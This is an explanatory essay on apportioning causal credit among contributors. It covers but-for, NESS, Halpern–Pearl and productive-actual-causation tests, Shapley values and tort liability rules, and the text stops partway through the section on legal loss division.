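# How an AI should apportion causal credit among many contributors

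## What it means to divide credit for an outcome

Dividing causal credit means stating how much of an outcome each of several contributors brought about. "Credit" here includes blame when the outcome is bad. Courts divide credit when several factories have polluted one river, epidemiologists when a patient with lung cancer both smoked and worked with asbestos, and economists when partners split the gains from a joint venture. These fields developed their methods largely independently, and machine learning has added more. The methods can give different answers on the same facts.

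In a case small enough to work by hand, a researcher, A, finds a flaw in a piece of software, and two programmers, B and C, each write a patch. Either patch is enough, so the flaw is fixed if A and at least one of the programmers act. All three act, and someone asks an AI to divide the credit among them.

There is no doubt or disagreement in this case about who did what or what would have happened otherwise. It is still not obvious how the AI should answer, partly because the request combines three questions: whether someone was a cause at all, how large that person's share is, and what anyone should do next time.

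### Cause, share and advice

People can disagree even about the yes-or-no question of whether B was a cause. A but-for cause is a contributor without whom the outcome would not have happened. B is not one, because the flaw would have closed without B. But B is a NESS cause, which is a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome, because A's finding and B's patch were together enough to close the flaw.

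Establishing that a contributor helped cause an outcome does not settle how much credit it should get. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern (2018) compares a candidate who wins an election 11–0 with one who wins 6–5. By his definition, everyone who voted for the winner is a cause in both elections, yet a single vote seems to matter less in the landslide. His measure therefore gives each of those voters a responsibility of 1/6 in the landslide and 1 in the close race. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) first defines whether an agent bears responsibility, then separately calculates how much using the Shapley value, which averages what the agent adds over every order in which the contributors could join.

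C can't use either answer to decide whether to write a patch the next time A finds a flaw. If B is certain to write a good one, a second patch changes nothing and C should work on something else, whatever share of the credit C got last time. If each patch has a one-in-ten chance of failing, independently of the other, C's patch raises the chance of closing the flaw from 90% to 99%, which may well be worth a week of a programmer's time.

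The moral philosopher Derek Parfit used rescue cases to argue that shares of credit are a bad guide to action. Suppose four people can save a hundred lives without help, and a fifth could save ten others elsewhere. If the fifth joins the four, an equal share of the credit is twenty lives, twice what the fifth would get by working alone. But the ten people elsewhere die unnecessarily.

Sempere, in *Shapley values*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from a case with two donors. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a project worth 15 units, which needs both gifts, or each can fund a separate project worth 10. If credit is what the world would lose without the donor, each can claim 15 for the joint project but only 10 for a separate one. Two donors who each maximize their own credit will therefore choose the joint project and produce 15 units instead of 20. Splitting credit for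 the joint project evenly gives each donor 7.5, so both would choose separate projects. But this works only if both donors choose separate projects. If Bob has already committed to the joint project and Alice compares 7.5 with 10, she will fund a separate project, and the total will be 10 units instead of 15. The donors need to compare the total value under each pair of choices, and neither way of assigning credit can replace that comparison.

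### The terms, and the case written out

A *contributor* is any person, organisation, AI agent, risk factor or piece of data to which someone might give credit. The contributors to the patch are people. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (2026) divides responsibility for a disease between smoking and asbestos, and leaves a remainder for background factors such as genes and age. *AME* (2026) is about AI outputs to which data, models and prompts all contributed. Anyone dividing credit has to decide which contributors to include. The list for the patch, for example, leaves out A's employer, who paid for the search.

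A contributor's *baseline* is what we assume the contributor would have done instead. For the patch case, we assume inaction, meaning that A does not look for flaws and B and C write nothing. Another possible baseline is that A, who reported the flaw on a Monday, would otherwise have reported it that Friday. Under that baseline, the flaw still closes by the end of the month, so if that is the outcome of interest, A's finding on Monday made no difference to it. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026), which concerns sequences of actions, defines an action's credit in terms of the course of events, the action and a stated baseline policy.

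Large sums can depend on the choice of baseline. *Involuntary Credit* (Brinsa, 2026) reports a proposal by the economist Joshua Gans that creators who lose heavily to AI should recover the gap between their actual income and the income they could have expected in a world without it. If the baseline were instead a world in which the AI existed but its developer had left one novelist's books out of the training data, the novelist's loss would probably be far smaller, since the model would compete with her almost as well.

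The *value function* v(S) is the outcome that would have occurred if only the contributors in the set S had acted and the rest had stayed at their baseline. Here v(S) is 1 if the flaw closes and 0 if it stays open. With three contributors, there are eight possible sets.

| Who acts (S) | v(S) | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| nobody | 0 | no finding, no patch |
| A | 0 | a finding, no patch |
| B | 0 | no finding to work from |
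| C | 0 | no finding to work from |
| A, B | 1 | a finding and a patch |
| A, C | 1 | a finding and a patch |
| B, C | 0 | no finding to work from |
| A, B, C | 1 | a finding and a spare patch |

The number of sets doubles with each new contributor. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) applies the same construction to the artists and brands whose work trained an image generator. Computing each v(S) directly requires training the model on one subset of the data. Twenty artists would require over a million training runs, so the paper estimates the values with a proxy that takes less computation.

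When contributor i joins a set S, i's *marginal contribution* is the change in the outcome, v(S with i) minus v(S). B's marginal contribution is 1 when B joins A alone, and 0 when B joins A and C, C alone, or nobody. A's is 1 when A joins any set that contains a patch writer, and 0 when A joins nobody. B therefore has four marginal contributions, one for each set B could join, and much of the difference between methods comes from which of these numbers they use and how they weight them.

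The table records results without showing how they come about. For that one needs a *structural causal model*, a set of equations stating how each variable depends on others, from which one can compute what would have happened under a change. Let A, B and C equal 1 if that person acted and 0 if not, and let F equal 1 if the flaw closes. Then

F = min(A, max(B, C)).

Halpern uses a forest fire to introduce the two halves of this equation. If either lightning or a dropped match is enough to start the fire, its value is the maximum of the two variables. If the wood is so wet that it takes both, its value is the minimum. The patch case puts a maximum inside a minimum. To find out what would have happened without B, we set B to 0 and leave every other equation unchanged, which gives F = min(1, max(0, 1)) = 1.

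One could also give B and C their own equations, since nobody can patch a flaw that hasn't been found. If b and c represent each programmer's willingness to help, the equations are B = min(A, b) and C = min(A, c). Setting A to 0 now stops the patches too. All eight values of v stay the same, but A's influence runs partly through B and C. Someone might also point out that the software's maintainer installed only B's patch. Representing that fact would take another variable, which might change the verdict on C. Halpern accepts that there need not be a single right model, and that the same event can be a cause in one model but not in another. He considers this an advantage because people can then debate which model better represents the world, and evidence can help settle that.

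### Diffuse outcomes, and why the shares may not add up

An outcome is diffuse when nobody can determine each contributor's credit by examining their acts one by one. The simplest reason is the number of contributors. For example, one song among the millions that train a music model may have a real effect that is too small to observe. Thresholds can also make an outcome diffuse. In an election with eleven voters, six votes decide the result, and additional votes don't change it.

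Contributors can also be substitutes for each other, like B and C. *What's a Credit Worth?* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of payment for musicians, models a music platform where two creators with similar styles add less between them than two with distinct styles. One contributor's effect may also depend on another's, as A's finding depends on somebody's patch. In one of Sempere's examples, a charity sends parents reminders to vaccinate their children, but the reminders are worth nothing unless the government has built the clinics.

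The obvious way to measure credit is to remove each contributor in turn and see how far the outcome drops, which is called the leave-one-out measure. It gives too little credit when contributors can substitute for each other and too much when they depend on each other, as small changes to the patch case show.

| Situation | A | B | C | Sum of the drops | Outcome to be shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
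| A, B and C act | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only A and B act | 1 | 1 | – | 2 | 1 |
| A's finding is a given; B and C act | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If C had never written a patch, A and B would each get full credit, because the outcome would have depended on both of them. If the flaw is already public and only the patching is being credited, B and C each get nothing, even though the flaw would have stayed open if neither had written a patch. With all three contributors, the drops sum to 1, but only by coincidence, because the double counting between A and the patch writers cancels out the missing credit for B and C.

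The arithmetic for two contributors i and j is short. If nothing happens without them, their leave-one-out figures are v(i, j) − v(j) and v(i, j) − v(i). The sum exceeds the whole, v(i, j), by exactly

v(i, j) − v(i) − v(j),

which is what the two achieve together beyond what they would achieve apart. For contributors who need each other the excess is positive, for substitutes it is negative, and only where it is zero do the figures add up.

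In real cases, credit based on what would have happened without each contributor can add up to more or less than the whole. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* gives the example of a debate round in which two of three judges vote for the winner, so the winner and both of those judges can each claim the entire victory. In Sempere's example, Newton and Leibniz each get no credit for inventing calculus, since either would have done it without the other. Scaling the figures to sum to the whole would give each of the three contributors to the debate victory a third of the credit, but it would not work for Newton and Leibniz, because zeros remain zero when scaled.

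### Why an AI might get the job

Dividing credit takes more comparisons than most people have patience for, and several groups, including funders, want the results. Sempere describes a case in which saving a life requires a charity to do the saving, an evaluator to find the charity, a writer to popularise it and a donor to give $5,000. All four could claim to have saved that life. Deep Funding, a scheme for splitting money among open-source software projects, has competing AI models propose the split.

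A second use is paying for training data. SOCAN (2026), which collects royalties for Canadian songwriters, is working with the company Musical AI on ways to trace how songs influence AI-generated music, so that the songwriters can be paid. They have yet to establish whether the tracing is accurate enough to base payments on, according to SOCAN Magazine's *SOCAN is exploring new technology to protect music creators*. Zhang and colleagues tested several such methods against what happened when they left out one creator's catalogue at a time. They concluded that the scores are currently too noisy for royalties, and that a fixed fee would be better for nearly all the creators in their audio experiment. It is also possible to pay people without working out individual causal shares. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) proposes that AI companies put a percentage of their EU revenue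 from supplying models into a common fund. Most of the fund would go to creators and rightholders through collecting societies, with a fixed part for institutions such as libraries and archives.

When a team of AI agents fails at a task, its developer wants to know which agent went wrong and at which step. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) tested language models on the full logs of 220 failed runs. Using only the logs, the best method matched human experts' choice of agent 65.9% of the time and their choice of step 30.3% of the time. Newer models have since overtaken the ones it used.

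The experts' answer is partly a convention. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) acknowledges that several steps in one failed run may pass the counterfactual test, and follows the usual practice of choosing the earliest. *DCFA* (2026) justifies the focus on that step by calling it the most actionable point for repair. That is a good reason to look there first when making repairs, but it doesn't show that the later errors were any less causes of the failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) drops the assumption of a single root cause and accepts several plausible answers.

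### Causal credit and desert

A causal share does not settle what anybody deserves. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a claim about desert has the form "S deserves M in virtue of B", where S is a person, M is a treatment, and B is some fact about the person that supports it. That fact can be contribution, but it can also be effort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of Nkechi, who deserves promotion for her contributions to scholarship, and Hans, who deserves praise for his efforts. Suppose that contributor B worked on the patch for a month while C adapted an old one in an hour, or that A had gone looking for flaws to sell to criminals and reported this one only when no buyer turned up. Most people would think differently of the three after learning this, but all eight values of v would stay the same.

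Blame also depends on what a person knew. Halpern describes a doctor whose treatment kills a patient. The doctor may be fully responsible in the causal sense but not to blame if he didn't know about the drug's side effects and had no reason to. Halpern treats blame as a separate quantity, the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear given what he knew or ought to have known. If one marksman in a firing squad of ten has live bullets and nobody knows which one, that marksman has responsibility 1 and the others 0, but each of the ten has blame 1/10. How much a wrongdoer must know is disputed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* discusses whether people must be aware that their conduct is wrong, or whether it is enough that they could have been.

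Some philosophers go further and deny that blame depends on outcomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, Michael Zimmerman denies that the consequences of a wrong decision, even foreseen ones, make a person any more blameworthy than the decision already did. If Zimmerman is right, even a perfect division of causal credit would not help us judge how much blame anyone deserves.

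Duty is harder to keep out, because labels that look purely causal can depend on it. If one AI agent invents a fact and a later agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it pass, correcting either step might have saved the run. Chen and colleagues assign the failure to the checker, reasoning that the system could still recover until the checker failed to do its job. That is a sensible rule for a developer, but it depends on whose job the checking was, and two people who disagreed about that would reach different answers from the same log.

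A promise can also create a claim that matches neither causal credit nor desert. If the software's owner had offered a bounty for the first working patch and B had submitted first, the owner would owe B the money and C nothing, even though swapping B and C would not change v. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) estimates how much individual training examples influenced a generated output, and similarly cautions that its scores alone do not establish copying or a right to compensation.

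## Deciding who counts as a cause

An AI that divides credit for an outcome first needs to know who helped cause it. Most tests for this come from tort law, the law on compensation for wrongful harm, or from attempts by philosophers and computer scientists to make the legal tests exact. In *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, Wright (2001) urges lawyers to separate the factual question of whether someone's conduct contributed to a harm from the policy question of how far the law should hold that person responsible. Legal vocabulary makes these questions harder to separate. In a study Wright cites, a quarter of the people interviewed took "legal cause" to mean the opposite of an illegal cause.

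### The but-for test

Under the but-for test, a contributor's act counts as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. CALI's *Negligence*, a casebook chapter on American law, describes the case of Gary Garrison, who fell from the upper level of a county rubbish station and sued partly because no sign warned of the drop. He and his wife had testified that they knew about the drop and had talked about being careful. The Oregon Supreme Court held in 2002 that the missing sign did not cause the fall, because a sign would have changed nothing.

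Whether something counts as a cause can depend on exactly what one imagines removing. A US naval hospital mistakenly prescribed Patricia Zuchowicz 1,600 milligrams a day of the drug Danocrine, twice the maximum dose, and she died of a rare lung disease. The court asked whether the drug had caused the disease and, separately, whether the overdose had, because only the overdose was negligent. The baseline is no drug for the first question and a permitted dose for the second.

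The but-for test fails under overdetermination, when more causes were present than the outcome needed. The standard example appears in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of US tort law. Rosaria and Vincenzo are camping separately in a dry forest, and each goes to bed without putting out the campfire. The two fires spread, join and destroy a hunting lodge. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, so neither camper is a cause under the test, even though the lodge would still be standing if both had put out their fires.

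More evidence would not help in the case of the lodge, because there is nothing left to find out. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), by contrast, two hunters fired towards a third man and nobody could tell whose pellet had hit his eye. More evidence might have shown which hunter it was.

Section 27 of the Restatement deals with the two fires by a special rule that counts each act as a cause if it would have been one in the absence of the others. That wording is harder to apply to another of the Restatement's examples, which Ferey and Dehez (2016) call "Paul's car" in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*. Able, Baker and Charlie each carelessly lean on a car parked at the top of a mountain, and it rolls over a low kerb and down the slope. The weight of any two of them was enough to move it, but not the weight of one. None of the three is a cause under the but-for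 test, or under a rule about acts that are sufficient alone, so the Restatement covers the case in a comment about "sufficient causal sets".

Many courts instead ask whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. As CALI notes, critics object that "substantial" has no fixed meaning. The phrase also gives a court or an AI no procedure for finding out whether Able's push was substantial.

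Ferey and Dehez explain the problem in terms of marginal contributions. The but-for test measures only what a person adds to the group of everyone else. Able adds nothing to Baker and Charlie together, but adding him to Baker alone changes the outcome, and the test doesn't count that.

### The NESS test

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed the idea behind the NESS test, and Wright worked it out in detail in 1985. To find out whether Able's push was a necessary element of a sufficient set in the case of Paul's car:

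1. List the conditions that actually existed, such as the three pushes, the low kerb and the slope.
2. Find a set of them that was enough to send the car down the mountain. Able's push and Baker's push will do, together with the kerb and the slope.
3. Take Able's push out of that set. Baker's push would not have moved the car past the kerb, so the set needed Able's, and Able was a cause.

The same steps work for Baker and Charlie. The set of all three pushes does not show that Able was a cause, because the other two pushes are enough without his. But the test requires only one suitable set. For the lodge, that set can be Rosaria's fire, the dry trees and the wind. Together they were sufficient to destroy the lodge, but the trees and the wind were not sufficient without a fire, so Rosaria's fire passes the test. Vincenzo's fire passes for the same reason.

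The test still rules some people out. Ferey and Dehez imagine a driver called Smith who was speeding on a distant highway when Paul's car went over the edge. Smith adds nothing to any set, so he was not a cause.

Whether someone passes the test can depend on whether the set can include part of another person's contribution. Suppose 14 units of effluent are enough to cause an injury, and one defendant discharged 15 units and another 13. If the set must include all 15 units, it does not need the second defendant's 13. But if it can include just 4 of the 15, the second defendant is a cause, because those 4 are enough only when combined with the 13. Halpern suggests asking what the first defendant could have done. If the only control was a switch that released all 15 units or none, there is no reason to consider a release of 4. The Restatement leaves it to the courts to decide whether part of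 one person's contribution can be combined with the whole of another's.

Halpern's more serious objection is that nobody has defined "sufficient". In one of Wright's own examples, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison takes effect. The poisoning and the drinking still seem sufficient for Pamela's death, just as they would have been if David had stayed at home, and the drinking without the poisoning is not sufficient. Claire therefore seems to pass the test. Wright's answer was that the poison would be a cause only if Pamela was alive when it took effect. Halpern replies that adding this condition makes the set no more sufficient than before, since someone who has drunk the poison is either alive when it takes effect, and dies of it, or is dead already. It is also hard to know where to stop adding conditions, such as that Pamela was not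 immune to the poison or that nobody gave her an antidote.

Halpern is right that Claire counts as a cause under the everyday meaning of "sufficient". Wright meant something narrower, as he explained in 2011. The conditions must bring about the outcome through causal laws, not merely imply it. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, expresses this with structural equations. A set of conditions is sufficient for a variable's value if that variable's own equation gives the value whatever values the variables outside the set take. A contributor is a NESS cause if a chain runs from it to the outcome and each link is a necessary element of a set sufficient for the next.

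To apply this to Pamela, we include a variable for whether the poison killed her. It could do so only if she drank it and nobody shot her first. The poison can affect her death only through that variable. Since the poison did not kill her, no chain connects Claire to the death, while David's shot leads to it directly.

Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, had already offered a version of NESS built on structural equations. Beckers rejects it because it misses an obvious cause. Suppose a trainee assassin is supposed to shoot a victim, and his supervisor will shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The trainee does, and the supervisor shoots. Halpern's version does not count the supervisor's shot as a cause of the death.

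### The Halpern–Pearl test

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl kept the but-for test but applied it with some of the circumstances held fixed or altered. Their best-known example is one of pre-emption, where one cause produces the outcome before a backup can. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first and breaks it. Under the ordinary but-for test, her throw is not a cause, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later.

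There have been three versions of the definition, and the one in Halpern (2015), *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, is the simplest. An event, or a combination of events, caused an outcome if

- the event and the outcome both happened;
- there is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if we hold them at the values they actually had and change the event, the outcome does not happen;
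- no smaller part of the event meets the first two conditions.

The model for the bottle needs variables for whether each rock hits as well as whether each person throws. Let ST and BT equal 1 if Suzy and Billy throw, SH and BH equal 1 if their rocks hit the intact bottle, and BS equal 1 if it shatters:

SH = ST
BH = min(BT, 1 − SH)
BS = max(SH, BH)

Suzy and Billy both throw, so SH is 1, BH is 0 and BS is 1. To test Suzy's throw, we hold BH at its actual value of 0 and change ST to 0. Then SH is 0, BS is 0 and the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw was a cause. To test Billy's throw, we change BT to 0. Suzy's rock still hits, and the bottle shatters whichever other variables we hold at their actual values, so Billy's throw was not a cause.

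The test for Suzy involves a strange situation in which she does not throw and Billy's accurate throw still misses. Halpern defends the test by pointing to how people argue about such cases. If asked why we blame Suzy and not Billy, we say that her rock hit the bottle and his did not, and holding BH at 0 keeps Billy's miss in place.

The two earlier versions also allowed other variables to take values they never had, which caused problems. Suppose that one man loads a second man's gun, the second man does not fire, and a third shoots a prisoner dead with his own gun. The original version counts the loading as a cause of the death, because it would have mattered if the second man had fired and the third had not. Halpern and Pearl fixed that problem in 2005, but others remained. If a candidate wins an election 17–2, neither of the earlier versions counts the two votes against her as causes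 of her victory, but both count them if there was also a third candidate who got no votes. The 2015 version avoids this problem.

It has its own awkward result in cases like the two fires, where it counts the fires together as the cause and each fire as only "part of a cause". Changing Rosaria's fire alone does not save the lodge, and holding Vincenzo's at its actual value only ensures that the lodge burns. In the case of Paul's car, each pair of pushes is a cause, and each person is part of two pairs. Halpern thinks that people often mean parts of causes when they speak of causes, and he sees some advantage in a definition that distinguishes a fire that needed both sources from one that either source could have started alone.

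### Switches

The philosopher Ned Hall argued that the word "cause" covers two relations. One is *dependence*, which means the outcome would have been different without the cause. The other is *production*, which means the cause brought about the outcome through a series of intermediate steps. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits first and shatters it. Her throw produced the shattering, but the shattering did not depend on it, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway.

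A definition generous enough to count Suzy may also count things that made no difference. In another of Hall's examples, an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way. Most people would not call the flip a cause of the arrival. Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, use an electrical version. A switch S sends current through one of two circuits, and a light Y comes on if either circuit is live:

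C1 = S, C2 = 1 − S, Y = max(C1, C2).

With S at 1, the first circuit is live and the second is not. The 2015 Halpern–Pearl test lets us hold C2 at its actual value of 0. If we then change S to 0, neither circuit is live and the light stays off, so the switch counts as a cause. The same move gave the right answer for Suzy.

Halpern knew about this problem. His test does not count the flip as a cause if the model has a single variable for which track the train takes, but it does if each track has its own variable. For the second model, he adds a ranking of situations by how normal they are. A train that fails to take the left-hand track when the switch is set to the left is less normal than what actually happened, so the test disregards that possibility. This gives the right answer, but the equations don't supply the ranking, and two people could disagree about it.

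NESS also counts switches as causes, because the switch is a necessary element of the set that made the first circuit live. To exclude them, Beckers and Joost Vennekens proposed that an event is a cause if it is a NESS cause of the outcome and some alternative to it would not have been one. This rules out the light switch, since the other position would have turned on the light through the second circuit. But it also rules out Suzy's throw. If she had not thrown, her rock would not have hit, so Billy's would have, and by the chain rule her not throwing would have been a NESS cause of the shattering.

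Beckers therefore weakened the comparison to get the *counterfactual NESS* definition, which depends on the path by which an event leads to the outcome. Suzy's throw shatters the bottle by way of her rock. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle by a different path, so her throw counts as a cause. But the two positions of the light switch also lead to the outcome by different paths, so the switch counts as well.

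### Productive actual causation

Lee and Bareinboim published their definition in May 2026, and say that, to their knowledge, it is the first one built only on structural equations to handle both kinds of case. It treats X having the value x as a cause of the outcome if there is an alternative value x′ that meets these conditions:

1. *Dependence.* Changing X to x′, if necessary together with some other variables, prevents the outcome, and no smaller part of that combination of changes would prevent it. The other variables can take any values, but they must be ones that changing X to x′ does not itself affect.
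2. *Production.* There is a path from X to the outcome on which every intermediate step changes as a result, and every intermediate step is itself a cause of the outcome.
3. *Asymmetry.* If X had been x′, then x′ would not have met the first two conditions.

The light switch fails the first condition. Changing S changes both circuits, so we may not set either of them separately, and changing S alone leaves the light on.

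Suzy's throw passes the test. It does not affect whether Billy throws, so we may set both throws, ST and BT, to 0, and then the bottle survives, though neither change alone would have saved it. The variable for her rock hitting the bottle then changes from 1 to 0, and that hit is itself a cause of the shattering. If Suzy had not thrown, not throwing would have failed the first condition, because the bottle would still have shattered if she had.

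Billy passes the first condition by the same reasoning, with Suzy's throw as the extra change, but fails the second. The only path from his throw to the shattering runs through his rock hitting the bottle. His rock didn't hit it, and wouldn't have hit it if he hadn't thrown either.

Their comparison with earlier definitions covers three types of case:

| Definition | Switch | Pre-emption | Overdetermination |
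| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halpern–Pearl (2001, 2005 and 2015) | wrong | right | right |
| Beckers and Vennekens (2018) | right | wrong | right |
| Counterfactual NESS | wrong | right | right |
| Beckers's 2025 version for nondeterministic models | wrong | right | right |
| Productive actual causation | right | right | right |

The 2015 version of the Halpern–Pearl definition gives the right answer in cases of overdetermination only by counting the causes jointly. "Right" here means that the answer matches the usual intuitions about a few stock examples, and support for the rival definitions rests on the same kind of match. Halpern concedes that he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the correct one, and that the most he can hope to show is that his is useful.

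The new definition also gives answers that many people would reject. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote into a man's coffee, but the assassin has already changed his mind and left out the poison. Lee and Bareinboim count the antidote as a cause of the man's survival. The equations for this case have the same form as those for the two fires, because the absence of poison and the presence of antidote were each enough to keep him alive. Lee and Bareinboim regard the intuition that the bodyguard prevented nothing as a judgement about what is normal, which one can add afterwards. Under Halpern's 2015 test, the antidote is only one part of a cause, and the assassin's restraint is the other.

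Speed also matters for an AI that has to check many possible causes. Lee and Bareinboim's program typically took less than a second on random models with 20 variables, each depending directly on at most three others. The programs for three older definitions exceeded a ten-second limit once the models had more than about 12 variables.

### What the model has to include

The paper's most useful finding may be that no definition can separate pre-emption from switching unless the model already represents them differently. Suppose a model assumes that Billy will throw if Suzy doesn't, and leaves out whose rock hits the bottle. The equation is then Y = max(X, 1 − X), where X is whether Suzy throws and Y is whether the bottle shatters. The light switch has the same equation if the model leaves out the circuits. A definition must give the same answer for the same equation, so if it denies that the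 switch is a cause, it must also deny that Suzy's throw is one.

Adding a variable B for Billy's throw does not solve the problem. The bottle then shatters if either of them throws, Y = max(X, B), so the model treats the case as overdetermination, with Billy as much a cause as Suzy. To get the answer everyone wants, that Suzy caused the shattering and Billy did not, the model must include either the intermediate steps or a more detailed outcome.

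Lee and Bareinboim illustrate the second option with a file server. Alice sends a file, and then Bob sends one. If the server keeps the first file it receives, only Alice is a cause of what ends up there. If it keeps the last, only Bob is, and if it merges the files, both are. If the outcome is only that some file appeared, it is overdetermined under all three policies, and both are causes. All the definitions Lee and Bareinboim compare agree on these cases, so the choice of outcome matters more here than the choice of definition.

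The disagreement is harder to avoid if the trainee assassin in the earlier example keeps his nerve and shoots. Beckers considers it clear that the trainee's shot caused the death. He models the case with two equations, in which the supervisor shoots if the trainee does not, and the victim dies if either shoots. Lee and Bareinboim use the same two equations for a switch that turns on a light directly in one position and through a relay in the other. Under their definition, the switch was not a cause, so the trainee was not a cause either, even though he fired the only bullet.

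They offer two solutions. The first is to record who killed the victim as part of the outcome, so that "dead by the trainee's bullet" and "dead by the supervisor's" are different results. The second draws on a legal doctrine under which a voluntary act by another person breaks the causal chain. If the supervisor's decision is a free choice rather than a mechanical response, we may hold it fixed while changing what the trainee does, and the trainee's shot becomes a cause. Both solutions are reasonable, but both require someone to recognize that the case involves a killer and a backup, and then choose a model that fits. An AI that builds its own model from a description could reach either verdict, depending on which steps it chose to include.

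Adding detail to a causal model does not always settle what counts as a cause. Lee and Bareinboim cite a proof by Halpern that verdicts under the Halpern–Pearl definition can switch between "cause" and "not a cause" indefinitely as variables are added, even if the additions don't change what would have happened to the original variables. Under Lee and Bareinboim's own definition, the verdicts stop switching in the series of models Halpern used, but they leave open whether its verdicts are stable in general.

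### The tests applied to the patch

In the patch case, F = min(A, max(B, C)), and all three contributors act. Only A passes the but-for test, since each patch makes the other unnecessary. Ferey and Dehez have a case with the same eight values of v. Three firms pour 50, 30 and 30 units of a chemical into a salmon pond where more than 75 units is lethal. The total is lethal only if the first firm and at least one of the others pollute. A court that used only the but-for test would hold the first firm liable and clear the other two, even though the first firm's 50 units would not have been lethal alone.

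Under NESS, A, B and C were all causes. A's finding and B's patch form a sufficient set in which both are necessary, so A and B were causes. A's finding and C's patch form another such set, so C was a cause too. Under the 2015 Halpern–Pearl test, A was a cause, and B and C were jointly a cause. Under productive actual causation, each of the three was a separate cause.

Now change the facts. The software's maintainer merged B's patch first, the flaw closed, and nobody ever used C's. To represent this, let P equal 1 if the maintainer merges B's patch and Q equal 1 if the maintainer merges C's:

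P = B
Q = min(C, 1 − P)
F = min(A, max(P, Q))

When all three act, P is 1, Q is 0 and F is 1. C's patch could have closed the flaw only if the maintainer had merged it, which did not happen, so no chain of NESS causes runs from C to F. The Halpern–Pearl test gives the same result. If we hold Q at 0 and take away B's patch, the flaw stays open, so B is now a cause in B's own right. If we take away C's patch instead, B's patch still closes the flaw. Under productive actual causation, C fails the second condition, as Billy did, because Q is 0 with or without C's patch.

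| Test | Which patch closed the flaw is not in the model | The maintainer merged B's patch and never used C's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| But-for | A | A |
| NESS, with "sufficient" left informal | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| NESS as a chain | A, B, C | A, B |
| Halpern–Pearl (2015) | A; B and C jointly | A, B |
| Productive actual causation | A, B, C | A, B |

The informal version of NESS counts C as a cause for the same reason that it counted Claire as one. A finding and a working patch still seem sufficient to close a flaw, whether or not anyone installed the patch.

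All eight values of v are unchanged, because if B had not acted, the maintainer would have merged C's patch and closed the flaw anyway. Any method that uses only v must therefore treat B and C alike in both versions of the case. To tell them apart, an AI would have to look at the software's merge history, because even knowing exactly what would have happened without each person would not be enough.

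The definitions disagree about B in another version of the case. Suppose C was watching and would have written a patch only if B had not, so C wrote nothing. If the model treats C's decision as an automatic response to B's, so that C = 1 − B, then B is in the trainee's position. Counterfactual NESS counts B as a cause, but productive actual causation does not, even though B wrote the only patch. Productive actual causation would count B if the model recorded whose patch closed the flaw or treated C's decision as a free choice.

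Even where the tests agree, they only list the causes, which can reveal little about how much each person contributed. Ferey and Dehez illustrate this with a bridge that collapses under 16 units of weight. Three people leave loads of 6, 3 and 3 units on the bridge, and then a 10-unit train crosses. The 6-unit load was enough to bring the bridge down under the train, but the two 3-unit loads were enough only together. NESS counts all three people as causes without distinguishing between their contributions. In the patch case, it likewise lists A, whom nobody could have replaced, alongside B and C, who could each have replaced the other.

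## Turning causes into shares of responsibility

After a court has identified the causes of a harm, it still has to decide how much each party pays. In the salmon pond example, three firms released 50, 30 and 30 units of a chemical, and any total over 75 was lethal. Suppose the dead fish were worth $90,000. Tort law has several ways to decide what each firm owes, and most of them avoid measuring causal contribution.

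### How the law divides a loss

| Rule | Who pays what | What the court needs to know | What the rule ignores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint and several liability | Each party owes the victim the whole sum, and a party that pays can claim from the others | Who was a cause | How much each contributed, until the payer claims from the others |
| Several liability by fault | Each party owes only a share that matches its fault | How badly each behaved | How much each act did to bring about the harm |
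| Equal shares | Every likely contributor owes the same | How many there are, and that none caused the whole harm or an identifiable part | The size of each act, and fault |
| Market-share liability | Each maker owes a share that matches its sales | Sales in the relevant market | Whose product harmed whom, and how each maker behaved |
| Proportional liability | Each party owes the loss times the probability that it was the cause | That probability | Who actually caused the harm |

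Under joint and several liability, the fish farm can collect all $90,000 from whichever firm is easiest to sue. This protects the farm if one of the firms goes bankrupt, but the firms must still divide the cost among themselves later. The firm that paid will want some of its money back from the others, and Ferey and Dehez suggest using the Shapley value as a benchmark for those claims.

If the first firm had ignored a warning and the other two had made honest mistakes, a court dividing by fault might charge the first firm $60,000. *Degrees of Causation* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) says that many legal theorists prefer to divide by fault because nobody had explained what it means for one person to contribute more than another. Under Article 3:105 of the Principles of European Tort Law, a set of model rules, a court would presume that each firm caused $30,000 of the damage, since none of them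 killed all the fish alone or killed an identifiable part of them. An equal split makes sense when a court knows nothing else, but this court knows that one firm released 50 units and the others 30.

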